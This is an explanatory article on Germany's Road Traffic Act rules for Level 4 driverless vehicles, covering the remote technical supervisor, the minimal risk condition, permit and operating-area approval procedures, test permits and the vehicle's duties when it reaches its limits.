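# Germany's Level 4 driving law and the remote technical supervisor

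## What the law allows and the terms it uses

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) has allowed motor vehicles to carry people and goods on public roads without a driver, both in regular service and for testing. The vehicles may operate this way only in areas approved by a road authority, and only while a person can switch off the driving function remotely. This person, called the technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), may work from a distant control center and does not steer. Sections 1d to 1l of the Act contain the basic rules, and a 2022 ordinance provides the details.

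### A shuttle behind a van

A driverless shuttle with passengers aboard may come up behind a broken-down van on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line down the middle. Human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and then pull around the van. The German government used nearly the same example to explain the supervisor's work in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021).

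The shuttle may not follow the other cars, because its equipment has to comply with the traffic rules that bind drivers. If the only way forward would break one of these rules, the vehicle must bring itself into the minimal risk condition (risikominimaler Zustand). Under the Act, this means stopping in as safe a place as possible and switching on its hazard lights. The driving that brings it into this condition is called the minimal risk maneuver. The shuttle then sends the supervisor data for judging the situation and a proposal for continuing the trip, here by passing the van on the oncoming side. This is called an alternative maneuver, and the vehicle may carry it out only after the supervisor has approved or specified it. The supervisor contacts the passengers, studies the data and approves the pass if it would not endanger traffic. The shuttle does the steering itself. If the supervisor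 refuses or does not answer, the shuttle stays behind the van with its hazard lights on.

The government's draft defined the minimal risk condition as any state that gave other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. It required a vehicle to stop and switch on its hazard lights only if the vehicle had reached its technical limits, developed a fault or come to the edge of its operating area. In May 2021 the transport committee's report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), moved the stop and the hazard lights into the definition and added passengers to the people whose safety counts. A vehicle entering the minimal risk condition must therefore now always stop, including when a supervisor has switched off the driving function.

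### Keeper, manufacturer, authorities

Before the shuttle could set out, its manufacturer had to apply for an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA). The keeper (Halter), the person or company that holds and operates the vehicle, then marked out the public roads it wanted to use and applied to the road authority for approval. The road authority is a federally owned company for federal motorways and usually a state body elsewhere. The roads it approves make up the approved operating area. In 2021 the government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future, so in practice "keeper" mostly means a business or a transit operator.

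The registered keeper must ensure that somebody performs the technical supervisor's tasks. The bill had required the keeper to perform them, but the committee changed this. Two official summaries match the bill instead. The Library of Congress wrote in *Germany* that the registered keeper acts as the technical supervisor and may delegate the task, and the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's slides, *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), likewise assign the tasks to the owner in principle. The committee's rule is more natural for a company, which cannot be a supervisor because the Act reserves the role for a natural person. The government explained in the Bundestag bill that it wanted no institution in that position, in case internal organization got in the way of the duties.

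The supervisor does not have to watch the shuttle throughout the trip. The bill describes the job as an Evidenzkontrolle, roughly a check that begins when something has become evident. The vehicle raises an alert, and the supervisor must be ready to respond at any time. One supervisor may look after several vehicles if the duties toward each are still met. The supervisor therefore depends on the alert arriving early enough. The Act requires the vehicle to signal the need for a decision with a "sufficient" time reserve (ausreichende Zeitreserve), but does not specify how many seconds that is.

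### More than yes or no

The supervisor may specify maneuvers as well as approve or deny those the vehicle proposes. Under Section 1e, when the vehicle cannot manage the driving task alone, its equipment must allow the supervisor to specify an alternative maneuver. The vehicle must check any maneuver the supervisor specifies and, if carrying it out would endanger people, enter the minimal risk condition instead. The blocked shuttle's supervisor could therefore reject the proposed pass and specify a different one, which the shuttle would carry out only if its check found no danger to people. A common summary says the supervisor may only approve or deny the vehicle's proposals. This is an easy misreading of the statutory definition, which mentions only the powers to deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers.

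In the usual vocabulary, the technical supervisor gives remote assistance, meaning advice or permission from a distance while the vehicle does all the driving. Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating from a distance in real time, and Germany has had a separate ordinance for it since 2025. On its English-language page about the Act, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport wrote that a Level 4 system may prompt the "external technical oversight to take over", which is looser than the statute and could suggest remote driving. The ministry's 2024 slides are more precise. They list "no remote driving" among the starting points of the 2021 reform and describe the supervisor as no substitute for the driver.

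### Level 3 and Level 4

"Level 4" comes from a scale published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation under all conditions a normal driver could handle). Only the difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters for the German law, and it concerns what happens when the system reaches its limits.

At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain situations, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person behind the wheel may look away. But that person must take over without delay when the system requests it. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), puts the usual warning at a few seconds. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system recognizes its own limits and can always bring the vehicle into the minimal risk condition, even if no human responds.

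The German rules for Level 3 and Level 4 nevertheless both require the vehicle to announce the need for a human with a "sufficient time reserve". In a Level 3 car, this gives the driver time to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel before the system stops driving. The reserve serves a different purpose for a remote supervisor, because the shuttle behind the van is already standing still. As long as it has stopped somewhere safe, a late answer mainly causes delay.

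Terms for automated vehicles are used inconsistently. The research service's overview gives the robotaxi as its example of Level 5, but also reports that manufacturers plan to launch Level 4 "Robotaxis" in Germany in 2026. The second usage fits the Act, because a taxi with no driver that may run only in one approved part of a city is a Level 4 vehicle. "Fully automated" is more confusing, because "highly or fully automated" driving has corresponded to Level 3 in the Road Traffic Act since 2017, while a "fully automated" vehicle is Level 4 in the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems. The Act's own term for Level 4 is a vehicle "with autonomous driving function".

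### From the 2017 Act to the present text

Germany legislated for Level 3 before Level 4. An amendment in force since 21 June 2017 lets drivers hand control to an automated system and defines the duties they keep while it drives. Few people have used this option. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for Level 3 systems in production cars, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand.

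At that stage, driverless vehicles ran only in trials. According to the 2021 bill, a trial vehicle needed a companion who could intervene at any moment, and its operator needed one or more exemptions from the states it drove through. The government wanted to replace these exemptions with a single national procedure. The ministry announced that Germany would be the first country to take driverless vehicles from research into everyday life, with regular service possible by 2022.

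The cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2021. In the transport committee, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats voted in favor, the AfD and the Left voted against, and the Greens abstained. The Bundestag passed the bill with the committee's changes on 20 May, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, consented on 28 May. The Autonomous Driving Act entered into force on 28 July 2021. It does not limit the technology to particular uses. The ministry's list includes buses on fixed routes, shuttles at off-peak hours, freight runs between distribution centers and cars that park themselves.

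The detailed rules followed in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV. It took effect on 1 July 2022 and sets out how manufacturers and keepers apply for their permits and what the authorities check. The most recent amendment, in an act of 12 May 2026, changed the section on test permits. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) reproduces the changes. In the draft of the same act, the government also proposed replacing "highly or fully automated" with "automated", which would remove one of the confusions above.

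### Why the law kept a person

In the Bundestag bill, the government mainly cited international law to explain why a vehicle that can always stop by itself still needs a supervisor. Germany is a party to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which was written for vehicles with drivers. According to the bill, the driver of a conventional car guarantees that it will stop if it has to, so something else must provide that guarantee when there is no driver.

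The government took the substitute from a September 2018 resolution of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. According to the bill, the resolution treats driverless operation as compatible with the Convention if a person, either inside the vehicle or outside it at any distance, can deactivate the system. The bill therefore introduces a responsible person who can deactivate the system from outside. It also states that the system and its users must meet the resolution's other recommendations. The ministry still gave this explanation in its 2024 slides.

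The bill calls the 2018 resolution a set of recommendations, so the government was relying on an interpretation of the treaty rather than on its wording. As the bill reports it, the resolution supports only the supervisor's power to deactivate the vehicle. At one point the bill also derives the power to approve maneuvers from international rules, but its better reason is practical. The government expected that early driverless vehicles would not manage every situation that people resolve by cooperating and bending a rule, so somebody would have to judge whether, for example, crossing a solid line was acceptable in a particular case.

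The argument that someone must be able to deactivate the vehicle does not by itself show that every trip needs a remote person. The committee extended the power to deactivate to passengers, and under the resolution, as the bill describes it, a person inside the vehicle is enough. An empty shuttle on its way to the depot has no such person, and a delivery vehicle may never have one. The argument also does not establish how soon the person who can stop the vehicle must answer a request to let it continue.

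Since then, the Vienna Convention has gained a new Article 34bis, which took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations and domestic legislation on its operation. This considerably weakens the government's reason for requiring a supervisor. A country that wants driverless vehicles no longer has to use a resolution to find a human stand-in for the driver; it can rely on the article and decide what its own law should require. German law still requires a supervisor, though, and Article 34bis only covers systems that comply with domestic law. Until the Bundestag amends the Act, a shuttle operating without a supervisor would break German law and therefore lose the article's protection.

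## Getting a driverless vehicle approved, and what has been approved so far

Before its first trip, a driverless shuttle needs an operating permit from the KBA, then the road authority's approval of its operating area, and then registration. The 2022 ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr sets this order by making each application depend on the approvals before it. Remote supervision comes up mainly in the approval of the operating area.

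### The operating permit

In its application, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the technical requirements in the ordinance's first annex and will continue to meet them as parts age. It also declares that it has checked the driving function against its own safety concept. It submits that concept along with an operating manual, an IT security concept, a description of the vehicle's functions and a catalogue of test scenarios. The manufacturer must supply other evidence that the vehicle can handle weather or road conditions that may occur in service but can't be reproduced in a test.

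The KBA examines the documents and consults the Federal Office for Information Security on IT matters. The manufacturer must also lend the KBA a vehicle free of charge so that it can check whether the documented security measures are present in the vehicle. For the driving tests, the KBA chooses scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue. Some tests must take place in real traffic, and testers may deliberately cause faults or take the vehicle outside its intended operating area. The test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people, but the requirement does not specify how much safer or which human drivers set the standard.

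At this stage, the KBA checks that the vehicle can be supervised. The vehicle must have the functions a supervisor needs, including a protected radio link, and the operating manual must enable the supervisor to respond correctly to faults. The road authority is responsible for checking whether anyone will actually supervise the vehicle.

The KBA can attach conditions to the permit at any time, and it must approve any later change to the vehicle before the change goes into use. This requirement seems to cover changes to the driving software, which would matter a good deal to developers that update it often. During market surveillance, the KBA may also demand access to software and algorithms.

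The KBA must revoke the permit if, for example, the manufacturer made false or incomplete declarations or withheld important data, or if an unapproved change means the vehicle no longer meets the requirements. It must also revoke the permit if a danger to life or limb "cannot be excluded". The KBA presumably has some room for judgment here, since no vehicle on a public road is free of danger and a literal reading would end every permit. It can suspend the permit while it investigates a suspicion, and the vehicle must then stay off public roads.

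### Approval of the operating area

To get this approval, the keeper gives the road authority a digital map of the roads, a description of the service's purpose and conditions, and the operating permit. The keeper also submits certificates of good conduct and licence records for the supervisor and other responsible staff.

Under Section 8 of the ordinance, the keeper must also prove that deactivating the vehicle and approving maneuvers are possible in this area "at all times" (zu jeder Zeit). When applying, the keeper need only declare that the requirements for the supervisor's qualifications, rooms and computer systems are met, but the authority may grant the approval only if the keeper actually meets them.

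The proof is the closest thing to a test of remote supervision in the approval procedure, but Section 8 does not specify how a keeper should provide it. Measurements of mobile reception along the route and a shift plan for the control center would be obvious evidence. In February 2024 the ministry published a guide with criteria for assessing operating areas, so that the authorities would decide consistently. The guide is only a recommendation, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

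The Act requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk condition when its radio link fails, so the Bundestag expected some failures, and "at all times" can hardly mean that the connection never drops. A sensible reading is that the keeper must show that a working link and a staffed control center are normally in place throughout the service area and hours, while the vehicle stops itself in the exceptional cases when they are not.

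The wording also concerns availability rather than speed, and Section 8 sets no response time. Suppose a supervisor can approve a maneuver at any hour but needs four minutes to get to it because two other shuttles are waiting. The keeper could still argue that approval was possible at all times.

The authority must also find the area suitable. The vehicle must be able to handle the area's roads according to its operating permit, and the roads must have any infrastructure it needs. Operation must not impair the safety and flow of traffic, or put people at considerably more risk than local traffic generally does. This risk standard is easier to apply than the KBA's, because it accepts that ordinary traffic already carries some risk. The authority disregards unforeseeable events. It may bring in outside experts, and it can at first temporarily ban passengers and goods, so that the vehicles run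 empty.

The authority must consult the local government concerned. If an operating area crosses a state border, each state decides on its own part after consulting the other. A shuttle line from Hamburg into Schleswig-Holstein would need two approvals, plus a third from the federal motorway company if it used a motorway. One approval can cover several vehicles of identical construction.

Under Section 10, the counterpart to the "at all times" proof, the authority must revoke the approval if it learns that deactivation or maneuver approval is no longer guaranteed during operation. It must also do so if the keeper no longer has a qualified supervisor or adequate facilities, or uses the driving function outside the approved area. If road infrastructure temporarily falls short, the authority may suspend the approval instead, but Section 10 does not provide for suspension when a control center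 temporarily falls short. The authority could still impose new conditions, since the ordinance lets it do so at any time.

All this depends on the authority finding out about a problem. It may inspect the keeper at any time, and the keeper must report relevant changes without delay, including every new or replaced supervisor. Inspections and reports would not necessarily reveal a control center that is fully staffed on paper but slow to answer.

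### Registration and passenger service

The keeper then registers the vehicle, presenting the operating permit and the area approval. The vehicle also needs liability insurance. The registration office records in the vehicle's papers that it is restricted to the approved area, and informs the road authority.

The loss of an earlier approval affects the later ones. If the KBA revokes the operating permit, it notifies the road authority, which must revoke the area approval. A keeper whose registered vehicle has no area approval must have it taken out of service without delay. The buyer of a used shuttle must also present an area approval before the office will transfer the registration.

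To operate commercially, a robotaxi company also needs a permit under passenger transport law, according to Kizilirmak's *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026). The permit may not add much work. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider its requirements largely covered by what the ordinance already demands of the keeper and the supervisor, and the authorities can grant temporary exemptions for trials of new kinds of transport.

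### Test permits and the supervisor on site

A developer whose system is not yet ready for an operating permit can apply for a test permit under Section 1i of the Act and Section 16 of the ordinance. The KBA normally issues it for up to four years and extends it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met and the tests so far have shown no reason to stop. The test vehicle is an ordinary approved vehicle that the developer has converted. The keeper has to submit a development concept that describes the changes and the functions under test.

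The concept must also explain how somebody will continuously monitor the vehicle. For automated functions, where a person still sits at the wheel, the driver does this. For autonomous functions, a technical supervisor who is "present on site" (vor Ort anwesend) does it, and somebody on site must be able to override the system. The ordinance does not expressly require the supervisor to be inside the vehicle, but a supervisor in a control center in another town would clearly not meet the requirement. The KBA may exempt test vehicles from Section 1e of the Act and from most of the ordinance, but not from Section 16, so it cannot waive the requirement for an on-site supervisor.

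Test driving is a poor guide to remote supervision because the person on site watches continuously, sees the road directly and can intervene physically, while a remote supervisor can do none of these things.

The tests still produce some useful information. Keepers must provide data on how often and for how long alternative maneuvers were approved, along with speeds, weather and faults. An operator could use this data to estimate how many requests a control center would receive, but not how long its staff would take to answer them. A developer may connect a control center during its tests and time the replies, but Section 16 does not require this, and the on-site supervisor would still be there as a backup.

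### What is on the road

In reply to an inquiry from the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the KBA said that no vehicle in Germany held an operating permit corresponding to Level 4 on 27 April 2026, nearly five years after the Act took effect. On 25 September, Kizilirmak wrote that Germany's Level 4 services were mostly still in test and pilot operation and that regular robotaxi service did not yet exist. Kizilirmak also reported that more than 8,000 robotaxis were in commercial use in over 20 cities in countries such as the United States and China.

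No German service was known to carry the public without staff on site. Regular service would need an operating permit, and a test permit requires an on-site supervisor.

Testing, by contrast, is common. The Bundestag's researchers report Level 4 public transport trials in many German cities. In Hamburg, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has tested the ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving version of Volkswagen's electric van, with safety drivers aboard. The KIRA project, run by Deutsche Bahn and the Rhine-Main transport association, has carried test passengers around Darmstadt and Offenbach, also with a safety driver. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz both aimed to start operating Level 4 robotaxis for business customers in Germany in 2026.

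Foreign companies are entering Germany the same way. Huang (2026) reported in *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* that in August, Momenta became the first Chinese autonomous-driving company to receive a nationwide Level 4 test permit from the KBA. The permit allows testing on many more roads, but an on-site supervisor must still accompany the vehicle. In September, the American company Waymo announced test drives in Munich and a public service toward the end of 2027.

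In November 2022 the KBA approved an automated parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for commercial use in one of Stuttgart airport's garages. The driver gets out and the empty car parks itself. This seems to contradict the KBA's later statement that no vehicle held a Level 4 operating permit. A likely explanation is that the ordinance has a separate approval, distinct from an operating permit, for functions activated after the vehicle has been delivered. Because the car carries no passengers and parks itself in a garage, the case reveals little about how a supervisor would deal with a shuttle stuck in traffic.

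On 9 June 2026, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, the TÜV-Verband, demonstrated in Berlin what an assessment drive for an operating area might look like. The demonstration used EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich. Auto Bild's *So macht ein Robotaxi den Führerschein* (2026) presented the event as a driving test for robotaxis, although its photo caption describes the drive as a simulation. Road authorities may hire technical services for such assessments, so the event plausibly resembled a real one, but it does not count as an approval.

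Kizilirmak regards the slow start as an understandable result of a law that puts testing and proof of safety before rapid growth. That may be right, but the technology could also be unready or the market too small. It is hard to tell which explanation is correct without knowing how many manufacturers have applied for an operating permit and what happened to their applications.

### European and UN approval

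Manufacturers can also seek EU type approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The KBA can issue this approval, which is valid throughout the Union. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area, vehicles that run between fixed end points, and cars that park themselves in designated facilities. It also has its own rules on how a vehicle may leave a stop.

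So far, the European approval has been available only for small series, which are limited to 1,500 vehicles a year across the EU. The European Commission explained in July 2022 that the technical challenges were still high and that it wanted to gain experience with the first commercial vehicles. It planned to have rules for larger series by July 2024. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported in May 2026 that the limit was still in force.

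A European approval can replace only the first of the three German steps, because it covers only the vehicle and its driving system. German law still governs the choice of roads and the supervisor's duties. The ministry issued its ordinance on 24 June 2022, six weeks before the Commission adopted the regulation, and the provisions on operating areas still mention only the KBA's national permit and permits from other European countries that the KBA has recognized as equivalent. Section 1 of the ordinance leaves the EU's general type-approval law unaffected, which presumably allows for vehicles with European approval, but the ordinance does not describe the procedure.

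The UN rules also apply to the vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems such as those from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Negotiators at the UN Economic Commission for Europe aimed to hold a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation that would also cover driverless systems. Such a regulation would make it easier for countries to recognize each other's vehicle approvals. A German keeper would still need an approved operating area and a technical supervisor, because the Road Traffic Act requires both.

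### The 2026 amendment and what is still pending

The act of 12 May 2026, which deals mainly with digital driving licences, parking enforcement and the trade in penalty points, did not change the procedure for regular operation. Its Article 8, in the version published by the Bundesrat, changes only Section 16 of the ordinance. That section used to refer to testing "vehicle systems or parts and their development stages" in order to develop automated or autonomous functions. It now refers to testing or developing such functions, which appears to clarify that the permit also covers a complete driving function. Article 8 also rewords the list of rules from which the KBA may exempt test vehicles. The Bundestag passed the rest of the government's draft largely unchanged, including the simpler term for Level 3 driving.

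At a hearing in February, KBA president Richard Damm proposed a larger change, a uniform national rule for approving operating areas, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026). This could spare operators from needing separate decisions on each side of a state border. The committee did not add the rule to the bill, and its accompanying resolution on further reforms concerns cyclists who have been drinking and the protection of emergency crews.

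Section 1l of the Act was meant to provide a basis for reform. In reply to a parliamentary question, the government said the ministry would evaluate the rules after the end of 2023 and report the results to parliament. No findings appear to be publicly available. When the Bundestag's researchers reviewed the obstacles to driverless vehicles in May 2026, they relied on studies from 2022, 2024 and 2025 by the innocam.NRW network, the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering and the TÜV association. Any evaluation would have had little evidence on remote supervision, because no vehicle had an operating permit and every autonomous test vehicle needed a supervisor on site.

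Those studies, and the companies and associations consulted for them, mostly identify the lack of internationally harmonized rules and technical standards as the biggest obstacle. A manufacturer that can sell a system only in Germany may never recover its costs. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association, calls for harmonized approvals, clear responsibilities and an end to duplicate checks.

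Bitkom also wants the law to make Level 4 functions practical in private cars. The supervision rules would then apply to private owners, whom the government did not expect to be keepers of such vehicles when it drafted the Act. Unless the Bundestag changed those rules too, an owner would have to arrange for a qualified supervisor to be available whenever the car drove itself.

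## What the vehicle must do without help

Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act lists ten things a driverless vehicle's equipment must be able to do, most of which concern driving and stopping without help. The list largely determines how much work the technical supervisor has and how much harm a slow response can do.

### Driving the whole area

The equipment must manage the driving task throughout the approved operating area without a driver intervening and without the supervisor permanently monitoring the trip. The government explained in the Bundestag bill that this covers the route and its conditions, such as the weather and the hours of service. A shuttle approved for evening service must therefore be able to drive in the dark. Its keeper could not plan for a supervisor to help it through the same difficult junction every night.

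The operating area must exclude any spot where the vehicle cannot follow the traffic rules. The government expected such spots where the rules are complex or drivers have to communicate with each other. Its examples were level crossings without barriers and adjoining farm and forest tracks.

The vehicle must follow only the rules addressed to whoever controls a vehicle. The government did not think that a vehicle could check whether passengers were wearing seat belts, so the keeper has to make arrangements for such rules. The draft required the vehicle to "comply with" the driving rules. The transport committee changed this to "correspond to", explaining in its Bundestag report that the vehicle's behavior must be equivalent in effect. The change presumably helps with rules written for people, such as a duty to be considerate, because a machine that cannot be considerate can still leave the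 gap that a considerate driver would leave.

The 2022 ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the vehicle to recognize roadworks, worn or misleading lane markings and missing signs, especially after storms. In rain or smoke it must choose a speed at which it can still meet the other requirements, even if that means stopping. When it gives way, its calculated time to a collision with the vehicle that has priority must stay above three seconds, unless the manufacturer can justify another value. When it predicts what other vehicles will do, it must assume that they can brake at up to 10 meters per second squared, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

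The Act also requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The government took these rules from a federal ethics commission's recommendations. The ordinance adds that the system may not prioritize protecting occupants over protecting people outside the vehicle.

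According to the bill, the vehicle must handle sudden, brief disturbances by itself in every driving situation within its operating area. If a child runs into the road, the vehicle has to brake or swerve without the supervisor's involvement. Remote help is meant for situations that last, such as a broken-down van or a traffic light stuck on red.

### Police signals and blue lights

In March 2021 the Bundesrat asked that the Act explicitly require vehicles to obey police officers' signs and directions, and to make way for vehicles using blue lights and a siren. The request appears in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2021), which prints the states' comments on the bill and the government's replies. The Bundesrat argued that manufacturers had to program driverless vehicles to clear the road immediately, because crews use these signals when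 lives may depend on speed.

The government refused the Bundesrat's request to list the two duties separately. Both are already in the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, Germany's rules of the road, and the government classified them as rules that govern vehicle control, so the general duty to follow such rules covered them. This reasoning is legally sound, and singling out two rules might have suggested that the others mattered less. The Bundesrat still had a practical point, since an officer's hand signals are harder for a machine to interpret than a red light.

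The ordinance later met most of the request. It requires vehicles to recognize officers' signs and directions and adjust their speed and path accordingly. They must also recognize emergency vehicles and respond with suitable maneuvers. After an accident, the ordinance provides a way for emergency crews to shut down the autonomous functions so that the vehicle cannot move off by itself while they work.

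Under the ordinance, a vehicle without conventional controls can leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor prompts it to. So a shuttle that has stopped in that condition in a narrow street cannot make way for a fire engine on its own, even if it recognizes the siren.

### Recognizing limits and reporting faults

The vehicle must recognize its own system limits (Systemgrenzen). The Act does not define the term. The government explained in the Bundestag bill that it had deliberately left the wording open because no single limit would suit vehicles of differing ability. It described a system limit as the limit of what the vehicle can do, which may vary by manufacturer and also depends on the operating area. Snow that hides the lane markings might exceed one vehicle's limits but not another's.

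The vehicle must report any impairment of its functioning to the supervisor without delay. The ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires it to monitor its driving equipment continuously. If an impairment affects equipment that the vehicle needs to operate safely in traffic, the vehicle must enter the minimal risk condition. If the vehicle has conventional controls, it must be impossible to switch the autonomous function back on while the impairment lasts.

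A vehicle can sometimes keep driving after it reports a fault. If weather or age weakens a sensor, the vehicle must offset the added risk, and slowing down may be enough. A supervisor could therefore receive a steady flow of minor fault reports from moving vehicles. The Act requires the supervisor to evaluate signals about the vehicle's condition, so these reports take up attention that a blocked shuttle may need.

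The vehicle's self-monitoring can easily detect a dead camera, but an error that makes the software mistake a pedestrian for a signpost may produce no fault signal. The KBA's fault tests check how the vehicle responds to known kinds of failure, so they can hardly cover errors that nobody has thought of.

### The triggers for a stop

The Act requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk condition, and therefore to stop, in seven situations. The table lists what else the vehicle does in each.

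| Trigger | What the vehicle does besides stopping |
|---|---|
| Continuing would be possible only by breaking traffic law | Proposes maneuvers to the supervisor and sends data for judging them |
| The vehicle reaches a system limit | Nothing specific to this trigger |
| A technical fault impairs the driving function | Reports the fault and, if the vehicle has a defect, uses a special slow driving mode |
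| The vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area | Does not continue beyond the edge |
| The supervisor or a passenger deactivates the driving function | Brings itself to a stopping place before the function ends |
| The radio link breaks off or somebody gains unauthorized access to it | Stops without waiting for an instruction |
| A maneuver specified by the supervisor would endanger people | Does not carry out the maneuver |

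A shuttle that keeps to its planned route should never reach the edge of its area, so this trigger mainly guards against navigation errors and diversions. It can also conflict with the duty to obey the police. If an officer directs traffic into a street outside the approved area, the shuttle may not ignore the officer or follow the other cars. It would have to stop, and the supervisor could not simply send it down the street, because the approval does not cover that street.

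When a supervisor or passenger deactivates the driving function, it cannot switch off at once, because it still has to bring the vehicle to a safe place. At the suggestion of consumer advocates, the transport committee gave passengers this power to make them feel safer on board. Its Bundestag report describes an emergency-off (Not-Aus) that makes the vehicle enter the minimal risk condition by itself. A passenger who uses it on a narrow bridge might therefore have to ride to the far side before the shuttle stops.

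The last trigger protects the public from a supervisor's mistakes. It applies when a maneuver would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, and its wording does not include damage to property. If the shuttle has already stopped when it receives a dangerous instruction, it stays where it is. The check depends on the same sensors and software that could not resolve the situation alone, so it may miss a danger that the supervisor has also missed.

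### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The committee's rewritten definition requires every vehicle in this condition to stop. The committee described it as merely more concrete than the draft, but the effect was larger, because four of the seven triggers had not expressly required a standstill. Under the draft, a manufacturer could have argued that a shuttle without a radio link was safest if it drove slowly back to its depot, whereas the enacted definition requires it to stop.

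The new rule is easier to test, and other road users can see when a vehicle has entered the condition. But it rules out continuing slowly, which may sometimes be safer than stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing. The Act deals with such cases by requiring the vehicle to stop in a place that is "as safe as possible" and to pay appropriate regard to the traffic situation. This allows it to leave the tunnel or clear the crossing first if it still can.

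A "minimal risk condition" is the one with the lowest risk available in the circumstances, and that risk can still be high. The Bundesrat pointed out in the Bundestag document that a vehicle in this condition may be an obstacle and a danger to traffic, but that in other cases standing still is the only safe way to prevent a collision. It concluded that leaving a vehicle where it stands is also a decision. The government agreed to the Bundesrat's request to review the wording of the supervisor's duty.

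In one example in the bill, a vehicle has stopped on the hard shoulder, and the supervisor approves a slow drive to the nearest lay-by so that the passengers can get out. The government called the lay-by "another" minimal risk condition, so the shoulder already met the definition, even though it was a worse place to leave people.

### How the vehicle comes to a stop

A vehicle can reach a standstill by braking hard in its lane or by driving on to a better place to stop. In the Bundestag bill, the government wrote that the vehicle must react appropriately to the traffic, the severity of the fault and how close it is to its system limit. Depending on these, it might pull over at the next opportunity instead of making an emergency stop. For example, a shuttle in thickening fog could continue to the next bus bay, while one whose sensors had all failed would have to stop roughly where it was.

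This remark comes from the explanation of the bill and, unlike the Act, is not binding. It also refers to the draft definition, but the committee kept the phrase about the traffic situation, so the remark is still a reasonable guide to the present text.

Stopping distance depends strongly on how hard the vehicle brakes. At a constant deceleration a, a vehicle traveling at speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a. The ordinance limits vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to an acceleration of 2.4 meters per second squared in regular operation, and this limit presumably also applies to braking. The table compares a stop at that rate with one at 10 meters per second squared, the most that the ordinance expects of other vehicles. It leaves out the time the vehicle needs to detect the problem.

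| Speed | Gentle stop (2.4 m/s²) | Hard stop (10 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m in 3.5 seconds | 3.5 m in 0.8 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 40 m in 5.8 seconds | 10 m in 1.4 seconds |

A hard stop could throw standing passengers to the floor and surprise the driver behind. A gentle stop from 50 km/h takes 40 meters, enough to carry the shuttle across a junction or a pedestrian crossing. It therefore makes sense not to use emergency braking by default, provided that the vehicle can still detect its surroundings and steer. The ordinance allows stronger acceleration when the danger to passengers and other people justifies it.

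For defects, the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr is stricter than the bill's remark. Every vehicle must have an emergency driving function (Notfahrfunktion). If a defect forces the vehicle into the minimal risk condition, it must use this function to get there, driving only at walking pace with its hazard lights on. The speed limit does not apply while the vehicle is braking from normal driving.

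A defective vehicle can do less harm at walking pace, but it also takes longer to reach a good stopping place. At 6 km/h, a shuttle needs two minutes to cover 200 meters. This is a nuisance on a residential street, but on a motorway, trucks would be approaching from behind at 80 km/h, and stopping sooner in a worse place might be safer than continuing slowly to a better one. Road authorities could reduce the problem by approving fast roads only if they have a hard shoulder or frequent lay-bys.

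The walking-pace rule applies only when a defect in the vehicle triggers the stop. A shuttle that stops because a maneuver would break traffic law, or because a passenger has pressed the button, may drive to its stopping place at an ordinary speed. A shuttle that loses its connection must slow to walking pace if its own antenna has broken, but not if the mobile phone mast has failed, because only the broken antenna is a defect in the vehicle.

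### Losing the radio link

The Act requires radio links, especially the link to the supervisor, to be sufficiently stable and protected against unauthorized interference. The draft had required "sufficiently secure" links, but the committee changed the wording to make it more concrete.

In the Bundestag bill, the government explained "sufficient" in terms of redundancy. If one radio link fails, another should remain. A shuttle connected through two mobile networks therefore need not stop when it loses one, but it must stop when the remaining connection no longer allows the driving function to operate safely.

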